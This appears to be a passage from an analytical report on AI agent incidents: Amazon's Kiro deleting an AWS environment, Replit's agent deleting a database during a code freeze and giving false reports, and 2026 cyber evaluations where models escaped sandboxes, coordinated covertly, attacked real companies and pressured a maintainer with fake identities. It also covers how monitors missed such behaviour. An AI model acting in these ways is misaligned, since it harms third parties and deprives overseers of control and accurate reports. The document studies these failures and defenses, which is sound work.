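Both sides have a stake in the explanation. Amazon sells Kiro, and its managers had set a goal for 80% of employees to use it weekly, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Employees who disliked that pressure may have been more willing to blame the tool. The employees spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't judge how much they knew.

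### Would peer review have been enough?

Amazon said it had added "numerous safeguards" but named only a few, chiefly staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. Peer review fits Amazon's explanation that an engineer had more access than intended, because a second engineer checks how that access is used. Amazon also responded more carefully than research on near misses would predict, since it acted on an outage it considered minor. But it may have settled on its explanation after choosing the remedy, because AWS had already added the safeguards when it published its account in February.

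Some outsiders reached the same diagnosis. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, said in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production, with or without AI.

Whether a reviewer would have stopped the deletion depends on what the reviewer sees. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. A colleague who only approves the engineer's access before work starts might see a request to fix a fault in Cost Explorer, and would have no chance to object to a deletion that Kiro chose an hour later. If each change needed approval, the colleague would see the plan to delete the environment and would probably ask about it.

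Even that check could weaken with repetition. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, an Amazon engineer told Nolan (2026) that people were relying on AI so heavily that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, but someone who only occasionally checks a colleague's request might be more alert.

Someone who attributed the failure to the agent's judgement would also ask why Kiro treated deletion as the best way to make the change. AWS could repeat the task many times in an isolated copy of the system, count how often Kiro chose a destructive action, and look for the missing information or ambiguous wording that led to it. The results might justify retraining the model, and might also justify a check on destructive actions that applies even when the engineer's role permits them, similar to Claude Code's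 classifier.

Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* takes this approach to later outages at Amazon's retail business, attributing them to language models' inability to understand the consequences of their actions. It recommends realistic tests before deployment, checks on the sources an agent relies on, and senior review of changes to critical systems. The agent-centred explanation therefore adds measures to Amazon's list without making peer review unnecessary. Amazon may have adopted some of these measures, since it did not name all of its safeguards.

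### How a Replit customer lost his database

Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, tried Replit in July 2025 and posted about it as he went. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) put his posts in order:

- On 12 July, he wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours.
- On 17 July, he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood, despite extra charges of more than $600 in three and a half days.
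- On 18 July, he complained that the agent was hiding faults behind made-up data and reports. It then deleted his database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software.
- On 19 July, he reported that he had recovered the data with a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state. The agent had told him this was impossible.
- On 20 July, he wrote that the agent had broken the freeze again.

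The database held records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin had expected protections that did not exist. According to SaaStr, his team never imagined that the version they were experimenting on shared a database with the live app. He also relied on a code freeze that consisted only of instructions to the agent, some of them in capitals. SaaStr concluded that Replit gave users no way to enforce a freeze. The policies that IBM developers wrote into their agents' prompts had the same weakness, because they too were only instructions.

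The agent's false claim about recovery could have made the damage permanent. Replit's quick-start guide already explained that a rollback also reverses database changes, as The Stack noted, but the agent had no access to Replit's documentation. Lemkin initially believed the agent but tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. He later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the claim.

The agent's messages are weak evidence of why it deleted the data. It told Lemkin that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and destroyed "months of work", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, although the project was about nine days old. A language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation, which may have little to do with the actual cause. Lemkin also did not publish all his prompts, so outsiders can't reconstruct the sequence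 of events. According to The Stack, "production" was a grand word for a quickly built experiment.

### Replit's response

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post on 20 July, which NDTV reproduced, that the agent had deleted production data while working in development. He wrote that this was "Unacceptable and should never be possible," and did not blame the customer. He offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. He also said Replit had begun separating development databases, used for building and testing, from the production databases behind live apps. Replit would then improve rollbacks and add a planning mode, in which users could discuss changes without the agent making any.

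Replit delivered much of this. Replit (2025) reported that by 1 August the agent could consult the company's documentation and a redesigned screen made it easier to tell the two databases apart. Replit later launched the planning mode, which Tessl described as read-only. According to the current version of Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can read a copy of the production data but cannot change the production database.

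Older apps took longer to fix. Some copied apps still shared a database with the original until Replit shut those databases down on 8 June 2026, almost 11 months after the incident. Replit's documentation still includes instructions for checking whether an old app uses one database for both development and production. SaaStr also doubted that the planning mode would enforce the code freeze Lemkin wanted.

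Replit's case weakens the idea that a company's explanation of a failure determines its remedy. Masad openly said that the agent had deleted the data, yet most of his measures limited what the agent could reach or made its damage easier to undo. The main measure aimed at the agent's behaviour was giving it access to documentation. Replit may have had little choice. The Stack reported that its agent ran on Anthropic's Claude models, so Replit could separate the databases itself but depended on Anthropic for any change to the underlying model.

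### The case for better access controls

In both incidents, a limit on access would have stopped the deletion whatever the agent's reason for it. That helps because outsiders still don't know which commands Kiro ran or everything that Lemkin typed. The same limits also protect against human error. King (2017) reported in *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week* that a typo led to a major AWS outage that year.

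Engineers can also test these safeguards more conclusively than they can test an agent's judgement. Suppose Replit gave its agent 300 tasks during a code freeze and it never deleted anything. The agent might still delete data in 1% of such tasks, because the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is about three divided by the number of trials. Real users' tasks might also differ from those in the test. With separate databases, an engineer can log in with the agent's credentials, try to delete a production table and see whether the database blocks the attempt. The result holds for every prompt until somebody changes the permissions or finds a way around them.

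Backups are testable too, because a team can restore one and time how long it takes. Nolan reports that Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code to update a website when it began destroying the live system, including a database with years of course data. A set-up mistake on his new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify which system was real. He recovered the data with help from AWS support. He concluded that he had relied too much on the agent and had removed safety checks by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish.

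On this view, calling such failures "AI incidents" may even do harm, because a company could spend months studying the model and leave its production database open to every employee. However commercially convenient it was, Amazon's explanation directed attention to something AWS could fix quickly.

### What controls designed for people leave out

The main objection to Amazon's explanation is that companies set permissions with human behaviour in mind. An engineer whose role lets them delete a live service will usually hesitate, ask a colleague, or never consider it, so an overly broad role can cause no trouble for years. An agent given the same role may use a permission that no person would have used for that task. Amazon is right that any tool with those permissions could have deleted the environment, but some tools and engineers may have been more likely to do so than others.

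Agents also make changes faster. Suppose people and agents both make one destructive mistake in every 10,000 changes. An engineer who makes ten changes a day would cause one about every 1,000 working days, or four years. If the same engineer runs agents that make 200 changes a day, they would cause one about every 50 working days. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Even if each change is no more likely to be a mistake, the number of outages could still rise. A faster agent also leaves less time for someone to notice a mistake and stop it.

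An agent can contribute to a failure without having any permissions. In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage that kept shoppers from checking out (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Amazon said only one of the four involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Restricting the agent's access to live systems would not have helped, because a person made the change. Limiting how far one engineer's mistake could spread might have helped. Amazon said its systems had let the error have a broader impact than it should have.

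Amazon's managers seem to have considered measures specific to AI after those outages. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established, and that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shopping site. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cites a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this to Fortune (2026). An early version of an internal document also named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but the reference was removed before the meeting to discuss it.

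Access limits also have to allow useful work. Replit's agent can't change a production database directly, but it can delete a column from the development database, and that change reaches production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy, and waits for the user to approve. The protection again depends on a person reading a warning, and many of Replit's users have no training in databases.

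This is a reason to design permissions and backups for agents, not to neglect them. For example, a team could give an agent its own, narrower role, cap how much it can delete in an hour, and keep backups where its credentials can't reach them. These are still access controls, but a team would choose them only if it expected an agent to behave differently from the engineer who started it. If AWS treated Kiro as an extension of its operator, as the Financial Times reported, that view gave its engineers no reason to restrict Kiro more tightly than themselves. AWS may also have let agents inherit permissions simply because that was easiest to set up.

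## When models under test reached real systems

Amazon's and Replit's agents did their damage during ordinary work, but in the summer of 2026 other agents did damage during tests of how dangerous they were. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that models had acted against real people or organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. All three employ specialists in AI risk, so general ignorance about agents probably doesn't explain the missing safeguards.

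Many of these evaluations are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. Evaluators switch off the filters that normally stop customers from using the model for attacks, to measure the most it can do. With the filters off, the safety of the test depends on how well it is contained.

### What the laboratories disclosed

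On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for solutions to a test. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion five days earlier, and OpenAI connected it to its own models on 20 July.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gave a fuller account. Agents that should have worked separately had found a way to exchange messages and divide up the work. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Most agents already had the correct flag but kept going because they wrongly expected the grading software to check how they had found it.

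OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents in 141,006 test runs, all in environments run by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The models had internet access, although their prompts said they did not.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and reached a database of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

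On 4 August, AISI's *Incident Report* described 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber challenge. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so they didn't have to escape from anything.

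On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The case dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had missed a set of transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did), which Anthropic found while preparing material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

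### Why the tests seemed safe

Anthropic concluded that it had to change how it modelled threats in test ranges, because an advanced agent could be dangerous even with nothing sensitive around it. In its July disclosure, it acknowledged that ranges containing only fictional scenarios may seem low-risk because "nothing inside them is real". Someone who thinks this way looks for danger in what the environment holds, such as customer data or the model's own files, and overlooks the agent itself.

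Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) shows that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence in these tests, the configuration of the test environment. When that configuration turned out to be wrong, nothing else prevented the models from reaching real systems. The prompts set no limits on where a model could look for the flag, nobody had confirmed that the sandbox was sealed, and no monitor could step in during a run.

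Yet Anthropic had been spending heavily on security. In early April, it began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, because it expected well-resourced attackers to target its Mythos models and because its own staff were using far more autonomous agents. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Most teams had met strict completion criteria by early summer.

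One result was that Anthropic's computing clusters blocked outgoing traffic by default, the kind of limit that Irregular's environments lacked. But Anthropic said the effort "missed" evaluations, especially third-party ones. Anthropic spent the money on defending against the threats it had in mind, mainly outsiders breaking in and agents working on its own systems.

Divided ownership could also explain the gap. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company knew the connection was open. An engineer who took the danger seriously might still have assumed that the other company had sealed the environment, much as some IBM developers left a risk to the team that had built the component. But OpenAI and AISI ran their own test environments and also left out important protections, so divided ownership can't explain the gaps at all three organisations.

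AISI's case is the closest to a clear example of an outdated belief. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, in its words, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as capabilities advanced. It also hadn't told the models to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training. A lack of tools explains the case less well, since AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, although fitting them to a cyber test without making it unrealistic takes extra work.

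OpenAI had tested its sandbox but missed a chance to recognise the problem. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, heavy agent activity crashed the internal service carrying the messages. The security team removed exposed credentials, blocked a known route to higher privileges and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July, the agents had restored their message board and internet access.

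The July response would have suited an ordinary outage with some leaked credentials. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the outage didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Although their response looks like another case of people fitting a new threat into a familiar category, hearing what their colleagues had seen in May would have helped them more than better beliefs about agents.

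The failures were also rare enough to escape routine checks. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its three July incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500. A reviewer reading a random 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of seeing at least one of the six. Even a 10% sample would have missed all six more than half the time. Reviewers who kept finding nothing would have had some reason to think containment was working.

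### Operational failure, misalignment or both

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Like Amazon when it explained its outage, Anthropic mainly blamed what the agent could reach. But it also said that Mythos 5 had behaved worse than it should have, whatever the model took its environment to be.

By 31 August, Anthropic was blaming a failure of operational security together with two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in a way that lets it carry on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The two diagnoses led to different work:

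| Diagnosis | What went wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Operational failure | Test environments could reach the internet | Hardened sandboxes with no internet access by default |
| Operational failure | Nobody had confirmed that the environment was sealed | A check of the configuration before every evaluation |
| Operational failure | Prompts didn't state what was off limits | Explicit targets, permitted actions and network boundaries |
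| Operational failure | Nobody could stop a run in progress | Real-time monitoring that alerts a person and ends the run |
| Misalignment | Models explained away signs that their targets were real | Experiments that change the evidence and inspect the model's internal state |
| Misalignment | Models kept attacking in order to finish the task | New pre-release tests and more alignment training |
| Misalignment | Some training tasks rewarded cheating | Repair or removal of flawed training environments |

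Some of the operational remedies are instructions to the model rather than infrastructure safeguards. Anthropic now asks evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The older wording became false as soon as somebody left a connection open, and it may have encouraged the models to treat real systems as simulated. The newer wording still applies if the sandbox fails, but unlike isolation, it works only if the model follows it.

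Anthropic also asks evaluators to confirm that each task has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task often look for one elsewhere. AISI and OpenAI had the same problem. AISI found that some of its prompts had wrongly led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed within the rules, although the agent also misbehaved when its instructions were correct. OpenAI is adding training that rewards agents for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.

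The work on training environments rests on the theory that the model learned to misbehave in training. In reinforcement learning, a model earns rewards for completing tasks. If it can earn them by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, it may learn to cheat elsewhere too. Anthropic was worried about this well before July. In February it discarded three days of training after seeing signs of reward hacking, and in April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after fixing them. But human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

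To test the theory, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems, and none of the ordinary models used for comparison misbehaved as much. The experiment shows that flawed training can produce this kind of behaviour, but not that it caused the July incidents. Anthropic only suspects that it contributed.

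### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic's July explanation relied on the models' written reasoning, which regularly described the internet as a simulation. In the September assessment, Anthropic admitted it had been too confident about the models' beliefs, since its only evidence was their own statements. A Replit customer had similarly learned little from his agent's statement that it had "panicked".

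The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the environment was real had little effect on the model's actions, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of the original evidence without the preceding steps. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real, which suggests that the model was able to recognise a real system but reasoned itself out of doing so.

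Opus 4.7 had made a different error. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A clear statement of scope would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but the evidence for Mythos 5 is less encouraging.

The new experiments also weakened one of Anthropic's reasons for optimism. In July, the company had pointed out that its most recent model stopped on its own when it realised its target was real. When the researchers re-ran parts of that transcript, the model continued the attack most of the time, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

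Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to tell how they would behave on the real internet.

AISI's researchers ran into the same difficulty. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning describes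 a simulation.

Anthropic's auditors had found no sign of misalignment this severe before release. They had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. Anthropic has since added such an exercise, so its tests, like the classifier in Claude Code, now reflect an incident it knows about. It expects that other gaps remain.

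The company also checked whether its monitors would have caught the three main incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, and Claude Code's auto mode classifier would have blocked two of the three. A monitor that reads transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that no real harm was taking place. Auto mode's classifier avoids that weakness because it does not receive the agent's explanations.

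OpenAI was more positive about monitors that read a model's reasoning. It calculated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But its investigators had used hindsight to improve how their monitoring detects this type of behaviour, so the result may overstate how well such monitors would detect a different kind of incident.

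AISI kept the two diagnoses apart. In its October account of the alignment study, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". Anthropic similarly thinks that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. It still studies the models because isolation sometimes fails and customers use agents on systems that can't be sealed off.

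### Two reasons for calling the risk low

Anthropic's new assessment of its models, published in August, raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with a chain of claims: the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and safeguards would probably limit much of the harm.

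METR's researchers reached the same rating in October but emphasized different reasons. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, judged the risk of catastrophic harm to be probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

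A year without a catastrophe could mean that safeguards are keeping the risk low or that models can't yet do enough damage. Which explanation is right affects what a company needs to install next. If safeguards are keeping the risk low, maintaining them may be enough for a while. If the models' limited abilities are, that protection shrinks with each more capable model, and better safeguards have to be in place before those models arrive.

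Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, before METR gained wider access to the company. Anthropic had the power to veto publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The review concerned catastrophic harm, so a "low" rating is compatible with Anthropic's view that the summer's incidents were serious.

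### Did visible incidents bring money that warnings had not?

METR and Anthropic had both given warnings. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed misalignment risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In June, METR (2026) gave breaking out of sandboxes as an example of agents overstepping their limits. Anthropic had described milder forms of motivated reasoning and recklessness in its documentation. Yet OpenAI's monitors, which already covered most of its internal coding agents, were not running on the evaluations that went wrong.

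After the incidents, all three organisations gave up time and research for better protection. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and also paused its riskier training for several weeks. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and put several teams to work on security. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the organisation had made the three promised changes and could resume most of its testing.

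The timing of Anthropic's search is the best evidence that visibility mattered. The company had held some of the relevant transcripts for months, but it began looking two days after OpenAI's announcement and found three incidents by the next day. The search was so quick that inability can hardly have caused the delay. Another company's failure seems to have prompted Anthropic to look, much as breaches in the news helped security chiefs win their budgets.

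But the April security effort came before any of these disclosures. Anthropic moved 150 engineers because it anticipated a threat, so it didn't need a public failure to justify a large expense. The incidents seem to have changed which systems it protected more than whether it would spend heavily on security. OpenAI attributed its stronger safeguards partly to the capabilities of its upcoming Astra model, so it might have tightened its controls that autumn even without the incidents.

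Competition may explain the earlier gaps instead. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that every leading company underinvests in safety because they have too much to lose by falling behind. He also thinks Anthropic avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck. If he is right about competition, staff could have understood the danger and still lacked the time to deal with it. A public incident would then change safety spending by making another failure more expensive, even if nobody thought differently about agents.

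The published accounts don't contain enough evidence to settle this. OpenAI refers to "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. Anthropic's 150 engineers also worked on reliability and privacy, and the company has published no comparable number for evaluations before or after July. Each organisation also described its earlier thinking only after learning what had gone wrong, when it is easier to identify an old assumption than to mention a budget dispute.

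Outsiders also cannot easily judge whether the new spending went to the right defences. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not agreed on how to measure the risk that more capable AI systems will resist human control. Even past incidents are hard to count. Anthropic's first search covered more than 141,000 runs but missed the January case, and a laboratory that never searched would have no incidents to report.
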